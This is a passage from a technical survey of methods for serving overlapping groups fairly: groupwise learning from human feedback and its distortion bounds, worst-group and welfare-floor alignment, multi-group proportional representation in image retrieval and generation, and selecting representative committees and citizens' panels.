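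Sharing a predictor also does not help people who must share one action. Suppose a town has to print either response A or response B from the example on a public notice. A perfect predictor would show that each choice pleases one half of the residents and disappoints the other. It could not satisfy both halves with one notice, because tailoring helps only when different people can receive different responses.

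## Learning responses that serve every group

A chatbot can give different people different responses, but its developer usually has only comparisons to learn from. Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), a method by Brodkey and colleagues, uses these comparisons to learn responses that serve every group on a list, even when the groups overlap. The method extends an earlier result about a population that shares one lottery, which is a fixed probability distribution over candidate responses.

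### How much welfare comparisons can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assign each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every candidate response and define *welfare* as average utility. They measure a training method by its *distortion*, the welfare of the best fixed lottery divided by the welfare of what the method learns. In the earlier Pell Grant example, the grant information has an average benefit of 0.52, but the chatbot learns to give other content with an average benefit of 0.44, so the distortion is $0.52/0.44 = 1.18$.

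Their model applies the Bradley–Terry formula to each person separately, replacing the difference in rewards with $\beta(u(a) - u(b))$, where $u(a)$ and $u(b)$ are that person's utilities. A larger $\beta$ makes choices follow utilities more reliably. A person choosing between a response with utility 1 and a response with utility 0 picks the better one 73% of the time if $\beta = 1$ and 98% of the time if $\beta = 4$.

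Gölz and colleagues compared RLHF with *Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF), which treats the choice of a response as a two-player game instead of fitting a reward. Each player picks a lottery over responses. A player's payoff is the *margin*, the probability that a random user prefers that player's response minus the probability that the user prefers the other player's. NLHF finds a lottery that no other lottery beats on average. Suppose A beats B in 70% of comparisons, B beats C in 60%, and C beats A in 60%. Each response loses to one of the others, but a lottery that serves A 25% of the time, B 25% and C 50% has an average margin of zero against all three.

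With unlimited comparisons, the distortion of NLHF is at most

$$D_\beta = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^\beta + 1}{e^\beta - 1}.$$

| $\beta$ | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | $D_\beta$ | Guaranteed share of the best welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 4 | 98% | 2.07 | 48% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 20% |

The guarantee gets worse as people choose more reliably, because only the noise in their choices carries information about intensity.

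Gölz and colleagues also proved that no method can guarantee less distortion when each person answers one comparison. Their proof uses populations like the following. Let $\beta = 4$, and suppose that 17% of people value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 83% value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The minority nearly always picks A, and the majority picks the alternative about 60% of the time, so A wins half of its comparisons, as does every other response. The data therefore can't distinguish A from the others, and when there are many responses, any method will usually choose one of the others. A has an average utility of 0.170 and the others only 0.083, a ratio of 2.05. This ratio approaches 2.07 as the majority's utilities shrink towards zero.

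RLHF can do much worse. Developers usually limit how far a model moves from its original behaviour, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. The NLHF bound holds for any such limit, relative to the best lottery within it, but the distortion of RLHF can then grow exponentially with $\beta$.

This can happen when most comparisons involve a response that the model can hardly ever give. Let $\beta = 10$, and suppose nearly everyone values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, while 0.02% of people value only B. If almost all comparisons involve C, the fitted rewards for A and B depend on how often each beats C. B wins 0.025% of the time and A wins 0.022%, because the few people who value only B almost always choose it over C. If the limit effectively forces the model to choose between A and B, RLHF picks B, whose average utility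 is one five-hundredth of A's. This requires the comparisons to come from a very different distribution than the model's own responses. Brodkey and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Oko and colleagues that RLHF with capped rewards has distortion of order $\beta$ when both responses in each comparison come from the original model.

### Why one lottery per group is not enough

All of these results concern a single lottery for everyone, and a lottery that is good on average can be bad for a group. If groups do not overlap, the developer can run NLHF on each one separately. If groups overlap, separate runs give a religious person over 50 two lotteries, one for over-50s and one for religious people, and neither run determines which to use.

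The developer could instead learn a separate lottery for each combination of group memberships, such as one for religious people over 50. But $K$ groups can produce up to $2^K$ combinations, and each comparison then helps in learning the lottery for only one of them, as with complete profiles of attributes.

GLHF learns one policy, a rule that assigns each user a lottery based on the user's groups. It compares the policy's welfare in each group with the welfare from the best fixed lottery for that group. A policy can beat this benchmark by giving different lotteries to different members of the group. In the earlier example of two groups that each approve of only one response, a policy that gives everyone their favourite has a distortion of 0.5 on the whole population.

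### One comparison, two updates

GLHF works on a single prompt with $m$ candidate responses and $K$ groups that together include everyone. It keeps one lottery and one weight for each group.

1. Every group starts with the same reference lottery, such as equal probabilities for all responses, and a weight of $1/K$.
2. When a user arrives, the algorithm mixes the lotteries of that user's groups. Each lottery counts in proportion to its group's weight times a learning rate $\alpha$. The algorithm saves the whole mixing rule, which also covers every other pattern of memberships.
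3. It draws one response from the user's mixture and another uniformly from the remaining responses, and asks the user which is better.
4. It gives the winner a positive score and the loser a negative one.
5. It updates the weight and the lottery of each group that contains the user, and leaves other groups unchanged.
6. After $T$ users, the final policy is the average of the $T$ saved rules.

If the mixture served the winner $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$ and the loser $b$ with probability $\pi(b)$, the scores are

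$$s(a) = \frac{\pi(b)}{\pi(a) + \pi(b)}, \qquad s(b) = -\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(a) + \pi(b)},$$

and every other response scores zero. A response earns more for beating one that the policy serves often. On average, the scores are proportional to each response's margin against the current mixture.

The first update multiplies a group's weight by $1 + \alpha r$, where $r$ is the average score of a response drawn from that group's lottery. The second multiplies the probability of each response in the lottery by $e^{\eta s}$, where $\eta$ is another learning rate, and rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. If the new lottery is farther from the reference lottery than the limit allows, the algorithm moves it back to the limit.

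Suppose a user belongs to two groups with equal weights, both learning rates are 0.5, and the user prefers A to B. The mixture served both responses equally often, so A scores 0.5 and B scores −0.5.

| | A | B | C | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-50s, before | 60.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 0.50 |
| Religious people, before | 20.0% | 60.0% | 20.0% | 0.50 |
| Mixture for members of both, before | 40.0% | 40.0% | 20.0% | |
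| Over-50s, after | 68.4% | 13.8% | 17.8% | 0.55 |
| Religious people, after | 27.8% | 50.6% | 21.6% | 0.45 |
| Mixture for members of both, after | 50.1% | 30.4% | 19.5% | |

Both groups' lotteries move towards A, and the over-50s' lottery gains weight because it already favoured A. The comparison also changes what younger religious people receive, so the data are not split by membership pattern.

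The example leaves out how GLHF gradually lowers a group's learning rates as the group's scores accumulate. Each reduction also pulls the group's weight and lottery slightly back towards their starting values. GLHF does not need $\beta$ or the size of any group as an input.

The proof for every group treats the two updates separately. The second update makes each group's lottery nearly as good as any fixed lottery on that group's comparisons. The first update keeps any group's lottery from beating the served mixture for long, because the total weight stays nearly constant. In the table, one weight rises by exactly as much as the other falls. The changes always balance because the mixture's own average score is zero, and reducing the learning rates adds only a little to the total. If one group's lottery kept beating the mixture, its weight would grow exponentially, but a weight that starts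 at $1/K$ can grow only by a factor of about $K$ before it reaches the total. The lottery's accumulated advantage is therefore limited to roughly $\log K$ divided by the learning rate.

### The guarantee about comparisons

For each group, Brodkey and colleagues define the policy's *exploitability* as the largest average margin by which any allowed fixed lottery beats it among the group's members. They prove that with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the exploitability on every group $k$ at once is at most

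$$\varepsilon_k = 8\sqrt{\frac{(m-1)H}{T p_k}} + \frac{8(m-1)H}{T p_k}.$$

Here $p_k$ is the group's mass and $T p_k$ is the expected number of its members among the $T$ users. The factor $H$ is the sum of the limit on KL divergence, the term $\log(2K/\delta)$, and a term that grows with $\log K$ and, extremely slowly, with $T$. The result holds however people choose, so it does not need the Bradley–Terry model, but the users in training must come from the same population as those the policy will serve.

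If the algorithm picks both responses uniformly at random, the factor $m - 1$ becomes $m(m-1)/2$. For 100 responses, that is 4,950 instead of 99. Drawing one response from the current mixture concentrates the questions on responses the policy is likely to serve.

### From comparisons to welfare

To turn this into a guarantee about welfare, Brodkey and colleagues use the inequality behind the population result of Gölz and colleagues. Consider one person, a response worth $u$ to them and another worth $v$. The margin of the first over the second depends only on the difference $u - v$. As the difference grows from 0 to 1, the margin rises, at first with a slope of $\beta/2$ and then more slowly, until it reaches

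$$c = \frac{e^\beta - 1}{e^\beta + 1}.$$

For positive differences, the margin is therefore at least $c$ times the difference and at most $\beta/2$ times it. Negative differences mirror this. Since $c$ is never more than $\beta/2$, it follows in both cases that

$$\text{margin} \le \frac{\beta}{2}\,u - c\,v.$$

Now let $u$ be the utility of a response drawn from the learned policy and $v$ that of a response drawn from the group's best fixed lottery. Averaging over the group turns the right-hand side into $\frac{\beta}{2}W_k - c\,W_k^*$, where $W_k$ is the policy's welfare in the group and $W_k^*$ is the best fixed lottery's. The average margin on the left is at least $-\varepsilon_k$, because no fixed lottery beats the policy by more than $\varepsilon_k$. Rearranging gives

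$$W_k \ge \frac{W_k^*}{D_\beta} - \frac{2\varepsilon_k}{\beta}.$$

As the number of comparisons grows, $\varepsilon_k$ shrinks to zero and the distortion bound for every group approaches the same $D_\beta$ that NLHF achieves for the population. Every group then gets at least 92% of the welfare of its own best fixed lottery at $\beta = 1$, and at least 48% at $\beta = 4$. But the error term is larger when $\beta$ is smaller. An exploitability of 0.1 can lower welfare by 0.2 at $\beta = 1$ but only by 0.05 at $\beta = 4$. People who choose more erratically therefore reveal more about the intensity of their preferences but have to answer more comparisons.

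The factor $D_\beta$ cannot be improved in general, because group memberships may carry no information about preferences. In that case personalising by group doesn't help, and no method can achieve a better factor on the coin-flip population above.

The list should include the whole population as a group, since good results for smaller groups do not ensure a good result overall. Suppose a population has three equal parts, one group contains the first two parts and another the last two, and everyone values A at 1 and B at 0. A policy that gives A only to the middle part has a welfare of 1/2 in each group but 1/3 overall, because the middle part belongs to both groups.

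### Groups whose members agree

A guarantee of 48% is poor for a group whose members all want the same response, and for such groups Brodkey and colleagues prove a better one. Let $\text{Res}_k$ be the welfare the group would have if every member got their personal favourite, minus the welfare of its best allowed fixed lottery. Applying the same inequality to how far each response falls short of a person's favourite gives

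$$W_k \ge W_k^* - \frac{\varepsilon_k}{c} - (D_\beta - 1)\,\text{Res}_k.$$

Suppose $\beta = 4$, a group's best fixed lottery has a welfare of 0.80, and its members' personal favourites would give 0.85. With unlimited data, the general bound guarantees a welfare of only 0.39. The new bound guarantees $0.80 - 1.07 \times 0.05 = 0.75$, which is a distortion of at most 1.07. If all members share a favourite and the policy may always serve it, the distortion bound approaches 1.

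Groups defined by traits that predict preferences therefore get much stronger protection than arbitrary ones. Members of narrower groups may agree more, but these groups also have less mass, which increases $\varepsilon_k$. If the limit on KL divergence prevents the policy from often producing the response a group's members all favour, $\text{Res}_k$ is large even though they agree.

### Coffee and blue skies

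Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on ratings, which they rescaled to between 0 and 1 and treated as utilities. The first study used the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which people rated four coffees from 1 to 5. The team set aside 375 people to help choose groups, which left 3,369. The six groups were everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people with little coffee expertise, people with children, and people who work from home.

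The algorithms received one simulated comparison per person, in which the higher-rated coffee always won and a coin flip settled ties. The team trained on 90% of the people and measured welfare on the rest, using 100 splits and 50 random seeds per split. *Worst-group distortion* is the highest distortion among the six groups in a run, averaged over all runs.

The second study used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of human participants. The model rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?", two of which were wrong, while playing 16 personas that differed in age, education, technical background and preferred writing style. The team combined separate ratings into 1,664 artificial respondents and used 1,497 of them in the analysis.

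| Method | Coffee | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with everyone as the only group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal probabilities, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

GLHF also had lower distortion than NLHF in each of the six groups in both studies. Much of the difference in the coffee study arises because NLHF, which trains one lottery for everyone, left several groups worse off than a random coffee would have, even though it slightly improved average welfare. GLHF lowered worst-group distortion by only 0.04 compared with the random coffee. In the second study, random answers did badly because a third of them were wrong.

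The theory gives no bound for these results, because comparisons that always follow the ratings correspond to an infinite $\beta$, for which $D_\beta$ is infinite. The team therefore also simulated noisier choices. At $\beta = 4$, GLHF had a worst-group distortion of 1.09 for coffee and 1.06 for answers, compared with 1.27 and 1.32 for NLHF. At $\beta = 1$ and below, a version of GLHF that compared random pairs did slightly worse than picking a coffee at random.

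Even at $\beta = 4$, the studies are too small for the guarantee to apply. The coffee study had roughly 3,000 training comparisons. With that many, at 95% confidence, the formula allows an exploitability of up to 0.85 for the whole population and 2.55 for people aged 45 or over, although no margin can exceed 1. GLHF did far better than its worst-case guarantee.

Choosing which responses to compare had a smaller effect than using groups. With random pairs, worst-group distortion was 1.09 for coffee and 1.10 for answers. Drawing one response in each pair from the current policy lowered it to 1.08 and 1.07, respectively. For answers, 674 such comparisons were about as useful as 1,347 random ones.

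None of the alternatives tested in the studies used group membership, which is an important omission. Four of the five smaller groups in the second study form two opposite pairs, such as very technical and non-technical personas. The groups produce only eight membership patterns, with about 170 training comparisons each. Running NLHF on each pattern would have been easy and might have worked as well as GLHF.

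Brodkey and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the groups partly because their preferences differed from the population's, which favours a method that treats groups differently. They had also explored the coffee data before choosing the groups. The distortion also depends on which utility is set to zero. Dividing a welfare of 0.6 by a welfare of 0.5 gives a distortion of 1.2, but adding 0.5 to every utility, so that the lowest rating is worth 0.5 instead of 0, would reduce the distortion to 1.1.

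### From six groups to billions

The number of comparisons GLHF needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but its computation grows much faster. The table below applies the formula for $\varepsilon_k$ to four responses and a group that makes up 10% of the population. It assumes 95% confidence, an exploitability of at most 0.1 and no effective limit on KL divergence.

| Groups on the list | Number of groups | Comparisons needed | Groups to update after each comparison |
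|---|---|---|---|
| Six groups, as in the coffee study | 6 | 2.1 million | Up to 6 |
| All combinations of 20 attributes | 3.5 billion | 10.1 million | 1.05 million |
| All combinations of 40 attributes | 12 billion billion | 18.7 million | 1.1 trillion |

Going from six groups to 3.5 billion multiplies the data requirement by less than five. But each person belongs to about a million of these groups, and GLHF has to update all of them after every comparison. It also has to store a weight and four probabilities for every group, about 17 billion numbers, and save a copy before each comparison. Ten million copies would hold about 176 quadrillion numbers. Storing only the changes would still take about 53 trillion numbers for a single prompt with four possible responses.

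Earlier work on prediction had already removed part of this computation. The method of Brodkey and colleagues follows the design in *Oracle Efficient Algorithms for Groupwise Regret* (Acharya, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, 2023). *Regret* is an algorithm's total loss minus that of the best fixed rule in hindsight, and groupwise regret is calculated separately for each group's members. The original algorithm of Blum and Lykouris kept a separate entry for every pair of a group and a rule. With 1,000 groups and a million rules, that is a billion entries. The algorithm cannot handle an infinite set of rules, such as all linear formulas or all lotteries.

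Acharya and colleagues instead run one ordinary learning algorithm per group to search the rules, and use another algorithm to combine their suggestions. The method is therefore *oracle-efficient* in the rules, meaning that it uses an existing search procedure instead of going through a list of them. In tests on medical costs and incomes, it consistently had lower regret in each group than a single regression for everyone. In some groups it also beat the best linear formula for that group, because it could combine several formulas for people in more than one group. But it still goes through the list of groups at every step, and GLHF inherits this limit.

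Deng, Hsu and Liu (2024), in *Group-wise oracle-efficient algorithms for online multi-group learning*, also removed the need to list the groups. Their method relies on a procedure that finds the group and rule that together maximise a given measure of loss. An efficient method of this kind is impossible if an adversary can choose the order in which people arrive. Deng and colleagues therefore assume either that people arrive at random, that the adversary cannot concentrate too heavily on particular kinds of people, or that the features of future people are known in advance.

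Their results are for predicting labels. After each prediction, the algorithm learns the correct label and can work out how well every rule would have done. A comparison of two responses gives it much less information. Even if a similar method worked for comparisons, the search could be as hard as the learning problems that limit auditing.

### What the developer has to know in advance

GLHF also needs a short list of candidate responses. The number of comparisons grows in proportion to $m - 1$, which is manageable for four coffees but not for every text a language model could write. A developer could have a model draft a few candidates, but the guarantee would then compare the policy only with lotteries over those drafts.

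The algorithm treats each prompt as a separate problem, and its guarantee does not cover generalisation from one prompt to another. Gölz and colleagues make the same simplification for NLHF. In the table above, a single prompt with six groups and four responses already requires about two million comparisons. Practical training methods depend on generalising across prompts, because most users ask questions for which nobody has compared answers.

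The developer must also name the groups before training, and a group left off the list has no guarantee of its own. Both during training and afterwards, the developer must know which of the listed groups each user belongs to. Brodkey and colleagues have in mind assistants with user accounts, which can draw on settings, custom instructions and stored memories for this information.

### Helping the worst-off group

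Other methods protect groups by a different standard. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, train a language model to minimise the loss of whichever group has the largest one:

$$\min_\pi \max_k\, \text{loss}_k(\pi).$$

The loss measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the group's comparisons, as in direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. During training, the algorithm gives more weight to groups with larger accumulated losses. It also adds the group's name to the prompt, so the model's answers can vary by group.

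This method works on full language models and many prompts, unlike GLHF. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small open model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, they treated a country's most common answer as preferred to another answer chosen at random. Compared with ordinary training, the method lowered the largest loss among the countries and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served countries. Each comparison belonged to one country, so the test did not involve overlapping groups.

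Minimizing the worst-group loss can leave other groups much worse off than necessary. Suppose one group is evenly split on every comparison. No model can predict its choices better than a coin flip, so the group's loss cannot fall below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The members of a second group agree on every comparison, so that group's loss could be close to zero. Once the first group's loss reaches 0.69, the objective cannot fall further, even if the model guesses at random for the second group. GLHF compares each group with its own best lottery, so a group that is hard to please does not lower the standard for others.

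Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on the worst group can be too conservative and reduce average performance, so they offer a version that balances worst-group and average performance. They also found that their method has little advantage over ordinary training when groups are similar in size and difficulty.

### Setting a welfare floor

Both these standards allow a group to have low welfare if little better is possible. A developer may instead want to promise a group a fixed minimum. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) maximises the average reward of a target population, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, while keeping a protected group's average reward above a floor.

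Their method fits a separate reward function to each population's comparisons, $r_1$ for the target population and $r_2$ for the protected group. It then trains on the combined reward $r_1 + \lambda r_2$ and adjusts $\lambda$ until the protected group reaches the floor. Since the fitted rewards contain errors, a cautious version raises the floor by the largest likely error, so that the resulting policy meets the original floor with high probability. If the data are not good enough to find a policy that meets the raised floor, the algorithm reports this instead of returning a policy. These guarantees assume that rewards are a weighted sum of known features, which GLHF does not require.

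Comparisons alone cannot show whether a policy meets the floor. Suppose the protected group values two responses at 0.2 and 0.6. Its comparisons would look the same if the values were 0.7 and 1.1, because only differences affect choices. With a floor of 0.5, the first response is acceptable only in the second case. Latham and Moharrami therefore require a reward scale with a known zero point. They note that a developer could instead require a minimum improvement over the reference policy, which comparisons can measure, but this would not guarantee any absolute level of welfare.

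The experiment used a public dataset in which annotators had judged which of two responses was safer and which was more helpful, rather than data from different groups of people. Safety stood in for the target population's reward and helpfulness for the protected group's. The floor required the policy to close 70% of the gap between the reference policy's helpfulness score and the highest score available. The trained policy scored −0.648, just short of the floor of −0.647, and scored −0.629 on new data, above the floor. These scores come from the fitted reward functions, so they show that the algorithm can meet a target it has estimated, but not that anyone was better off.

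Floors can also conflict, unlike GLHF's benchmarks. If one group's best fixed lottery has a welfare of 0.3, GLHF at $\beta = 1$ eventually guarantees that group about 0.28, while a floor of 0.5 may be impossible to meet. Even a floor that can be met may leave other people worse off. In simulations in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), raising a floor for individuals helped those who would otherwise have fallen below it, but reduced average welfare somewhat.

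## Representing every group in a set of outputs

GLHF chooses one response for one user. For systems that produce many outputs at once, such as a page of image search results, the question is whether the whole set reflects a population. In 2015, women made up 10% of the top 100 Google Images results for "CEO", although 28% of US chief executives were women. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation in Retrieval* (Oesterling, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2024) cites this finding and extends the comparison from a few listed groups to a whole class of groups.

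### The largest gap

Their measure, *multi-group proportional representation* (MPR), is the largest gap between an average in the retrieved set and the same average in a reference population:

$$\text{MPR} = \sup_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \left| \frac{1}{k} \sum_{x \in R} c(x) - \mathbb{E}_{Q}[c(X)] \right|$$

Here $R$ is the set of $k$ retrieved items, $Q$ is the reference population, $\mathcal{C}$ is a class of functions, and sup means the largest value over the class. If $c(x)$ is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, the two averages are the group's shares of the retrieved set and of the population. Lower values are better, and zero is a perfect match. The groups are made up of the people shown in the images, who may not resemble the people searching.

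Suppose half of a population are women, 20% are Black and the rest are white, and race and gender are independent. A search returns these ten images:

| Group | Share of population | Images |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 40% | 3 |
| White women | 40% | 5 |
| Black men | 10% | 2 |
| Black women | 10% | 0 |

Five images show women and two show Black people, so the set matches the population exactly by gender and by race. The MPR is zero if the class contains only the gender and racial groups, but 0.1 if it also contains their combinations, because Black women make up 10% of the population but appear in none of the images. A set with four white men, four white women, one Black man and one Black woman would match the population on every combination.

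When a set leaves out a group entirely, that group's gap equals its share of the population. A developer who accepts an MPR of 0.05 could therefore accept a set that leaves out a group smaller than 5% of the population. Multicalibration, as defined earlier, protects small groups better.

### Finding the gap without listing groups

As with multicalibration, a learning algorithm can replace the list of groups. Oesterling and colleagues give each retrieved item the label $1/k$, each of the $m$ items in a reference dataset the label $-1/m$, and all other items the label 0. The sum of $c(x)$ times the label over all items is then exactly the gap for $c$. If every function in the class takes only the values −1 and 1, the squared error of predicting the labels $a_i$ is

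$$\sum_i (c(x_i) - a_i)^2 = \text{constant} - 2\sum_i c(x_i)\,a_i,$$

so the function that fits the labels best is also the one with the largest gap. A second regression with the signs of the labels reversed finds gaps in the other direction. If an ordinary regression can tell retrieved people from reference people by their attributes, some group is over- or under-represented.

Other classes contain functions of any size, so Oesterling and colleagues rescale them to keep the MPR between 0 and 1. The result is no longer a gap in percentage points. For some classes a formula replaces the regression. If a *kernel*, a similarity score $K$ between two items, defines the class, then

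$$\text{MPR}^2 = \overline{K}(\text{set}, \text{set}) - 2\,\overline{K}(\text{set}, \text{reference}) + \overline{K}(\text{reference}, \text{reference}),$$

where $\overline{K}$ is the average similarity over all pairs.

*Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (Jung, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for decision trees that ask about $\ell$ yes-or-no attributes. For each choice of $\ell$ attributes, the formula adds up the absolute gaps between each combination's share of the images and its share of the population. The MPR is the largest of these sums. In the ten-image example, each of the four combinations is off by 0.1, so the MPR is 0.4. It is higher than before because a tree can treat several combinations as one group. Black men and white women together make up 70% of the images but 50% of the population, a gap of 0.2, and using −1 and 1 instead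 of 0 and 1 doubles this to 0.4.

The reference dataset can be fairly small. A group's share is an average over the whole dataset, so the earlier sampling formula applies to the total number of items instead of the number from each group. With 5,133 items, a developer can estimate the shares of all 3.5 billion combinations of 20 attributes to within 5 percentage points. That margin of error is too large for small groups, and reducing it to half a percentage point takes about 513,000 items.

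For infinite classes of functions with values −1 and 1, Oesterling and colleagues give the bound

$$m \ge \frac{32V}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2},$$

where $V$ is the VC dimension, $M$ is the number of queries, $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error and $\delta$ is the chance of exceeding it. With $V = 10$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a thousand queries and 95% confidence, this is about 32,500 items. A million queries would require only 345 more. However, the proof drops a logarithmic factor, and restoring it raises the requirement to about 80,000.

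### Adding one constraint at a time

Oesterling and colleagues also designed a retrieval algorithm, MOPR, that looks for the items most similar to a query while keeping the MPR below a limit $\rho$:

1. Retrieve the $k$ items most similar to the query.
2. Use regression to find the function with the largest gap. Stop if the gap is at most $\rho$.
3. Add a constraint that this function's gap must be at most $\rho$, and keep all earlier constraints.
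4. Find the selection with the highest total similarity that satisfies the constraints. To make this fast, allow fractions of items, then keep the $k$ items with the largest fractions. Return to step 2.

The rounding in step 4 can break the constraints when $\rho$ is very small, and the algorithm may need many rounds. In tests with 50 images per query, 50 rounds took about four seconds.

The tests used three image collections, CelebA, UTKFace and Occupations, and queries such as "A photo of a programmer". On UTKFace, the target was for each of ten combinations of gender and race to make up 10% of the images. The table gives averages over ten queries. The MMR method trades similarity to the query against variety among the images, and PBM balances only predicted gender.

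| Method | Men | Smallest combination | Largest combination | Similarity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar images | 67.8% | 1.4% | 21.2% | 100% |
| MMR | 64.6% | 2.6% | 28.8% | 80% |
| PBM | 58.6% | 1.2% | 19.8% | 94% |
| MOPR, weighted sums | 50.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% | 90% |
| MOPR, decision trees | 50.4% | 8.8% | 11.0% | – |

MOPR came much closer to the target than the other methods and kept about 90% of the similarity. The version with weighted sums is exact only in its totals for gender and for race, although the paper describes it as perfectly balanced across intersectional groups. A weighted sum of separate attributes cannot detect a missing combination if the totals are right, so it would also give the ten-image example a score of zero. Decision trees can detect the combinations and brought the shares closer to 10%.

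On CelebA and Occupations, MOPR could not bring the MPR close to zero. Oesterling and colleagues suspect that label errors are the cause, because classifiers predicted attributes such as race and age. Occupations does include each person's true job, and judged by those labels, MOPR found the right occupation about as often as the other methods.

### Training an image generator

A text-to-image model has no fixed database to choose from, so Jung and colleagues compare a sample of the images it generates for a prompt with the reference. They note that 27 attributes can define over 7 billion groups, and measuring every group would take about that many images. When there are many attributes, they therefore recommend simpler classes, such as shallow decision trees.

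They also trained a model to lower its MPR. If each update corrects only the function with the largest gap, the model may improve on gender, then lose that progress when later updates correct for race. The training method therefore stores recent images and the functions that had the largest gaps in earlier updates, and minimises the sum of the gaps over all the stored functions. Because images are stored, the model doesn't have to generate a large new sample at every step. A penalty for moving away from the original model's images protects image quality.

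Jung and colleagues compared the methods on prompts about occupations such as chef, nurse and taxi driver. FairDiffusion, an earlier method, corrects only gender, while ITI-GEN corrects gender, age and race.

| Method | MPR for gender | MPR for gender, age and race | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.18 | 1.89 | 0.31 |
| FairDiffusion | 0.27 | 1.32 | 0.31 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
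| Training on MPR | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Correcting only gender left most of the combined gap. Training on MPR did best, which is partly expected because the test used the same measure. The numbers are useful for comparing methods but hard to interpret on their own. If the reference has equal numbers of men and women, the decision-tree formula cannot give more than 1 for gender, so the figure of 1.18 must come from a different scale or reference.

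These experiments used versions of Stable Diffusion that are now several generations old, but newer systems have similar problems. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) found that Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 overwhelmingly showed white, light-skinned people when the prompt did not specify race, though the two models differed sharply in the genders they showed. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) found that every model it tested over-represented people under 40, and most over-represented people who looked white. It also found that some combinations of attributes were under-represented in ways that the share of each attribute alone did not show.

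Outsiders cannot retrain closed commercial models, but they can change the prompts. In *KG-FairDiff* (2026), a language model proposes a new prompt, and the system accepts the prompt only if it reduces a measure of unfairness and preserves the user's meaning. In *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026), the user chooses a target share for each group, and a language model writes a separate prompt for each group, such as "a doctor with dark skin". This gives the user direct control but again requires a list of groups.

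### Copying the reference

A low MPR means only that the outputs resemble the reference dataset. If 80% of the doctors in that dataset are men, a set of images with the same proportion gets a perfect score, whatever the reason for the imbalance.

An equal split can also be the wrong target. Jung and colleagues used the prompt "A photo of a computer programmer for the ENIAC", an early electronic computer whose six best-known programmers were all women. FairDiffusion's images had an MPR of only 0.03 when compared with an equal split. The same images had an MPR of 0.32 when compared with the top 100 Google Images results, which mostly showed women. The result therefore depends on who chooses the reference and for what purpose.

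### Sets that cannot match

Even with a good reference, a small set cannot reflect every group. Ten images contain at most ten of the roughly one million profiles that 20 yes-or-no attributes define. If the class includes every possible set of profiles, one of its groups consists of exactly the profiles in those images. If all profiles are equally common, that group makes up about 0.001% of the population but 100% of the images, so any ten images have an MPR close to 1.

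A simpler class of groups makes the goal more realistic. By the earlier sampling formula, a random sample of 754 people would, with 95% probability, match the population to within 10 percentage points on all 87,441 combinations of up to four attributes. With 50 people, the formula guarantees a match only to within 39 points. A carefully chosen set of 50 could do better, but finding the best one can be very hard.

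Lang and Skowron (2015), in *Multi-Attribute Proportional Representation*, proved this even for the easier goal of matching each attribute separately. In their example, a research department wants four members for a recruiting committee from a pool of ten. After rounding, its targets are:

- two women and two men
- two specialists in area A, one in B and one in C
- one junior and three senior researchers
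- one local and three external members

No committee meets all of these targets. Both specialists in area C are junior, so the other three members must be senior. All the senior candidates in area A are men and all those in area B are women, so the member from area C must be the woman, Laura, who is local. Both members from area A must then be external, but only one senior candidate in that area is external.

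With ten candidates, the department can try every committee. In general, though, Lang and Skowron proved that deciding whether a perfect committee exists is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it unless P = NP. Their proof translates a known hard problem, deciding whether $k$ sets from a collection of three-element sets can cover each of $3k$ elements exactly once, into a choice of committee. Each set becomes a candidate, and each element becomes an attribute that exactly one committee member should have.

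The problem is easier in two cases. If the number of attributes is fixed, a polynomial-time algorithm exists. If the pool has at least $k$ candidates with every combination of attributes, the department can work out the numbers for each attribute separately and then find people who fit. An image generator is closer to the second case than a database is, because it can make new images of scarce combinations.

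### Selecting a citizens' panel

Organisers of citizens' assemblies face the same problem when selecting people. These assemblies are randomly selected panels that discuss a public question and propose policy. Organisers invite a large random sample of people, and those who accept form a pool of volunteers. An algorithm then draws a panel that meets quotas, for example that between 20 and 23 of 100 members have a college degree.

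de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, note that finding a valid panel is NP-hard even with only three attributes. They also explain why organisers generally cannot set quotas for combinations of attributes: there are too many combinations, and often nobody knows their shares of the population. Their paper therefore aims for *intersectional diversity*, meaning a wide variety of combinations on the panel and no unnecessary correlations between attributes. Unlike proportional representation, this does not require any group to have a particular share.

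The MaxEntropy algorithm gives every valid panel the same chance of selection. Drawing random panels until one meets the quotas would do the same, but it would take far too long. MaxEntropy is faster because it counts the valid ways to complete a partial panel. It found panels for 78 of 86 real selection problems.

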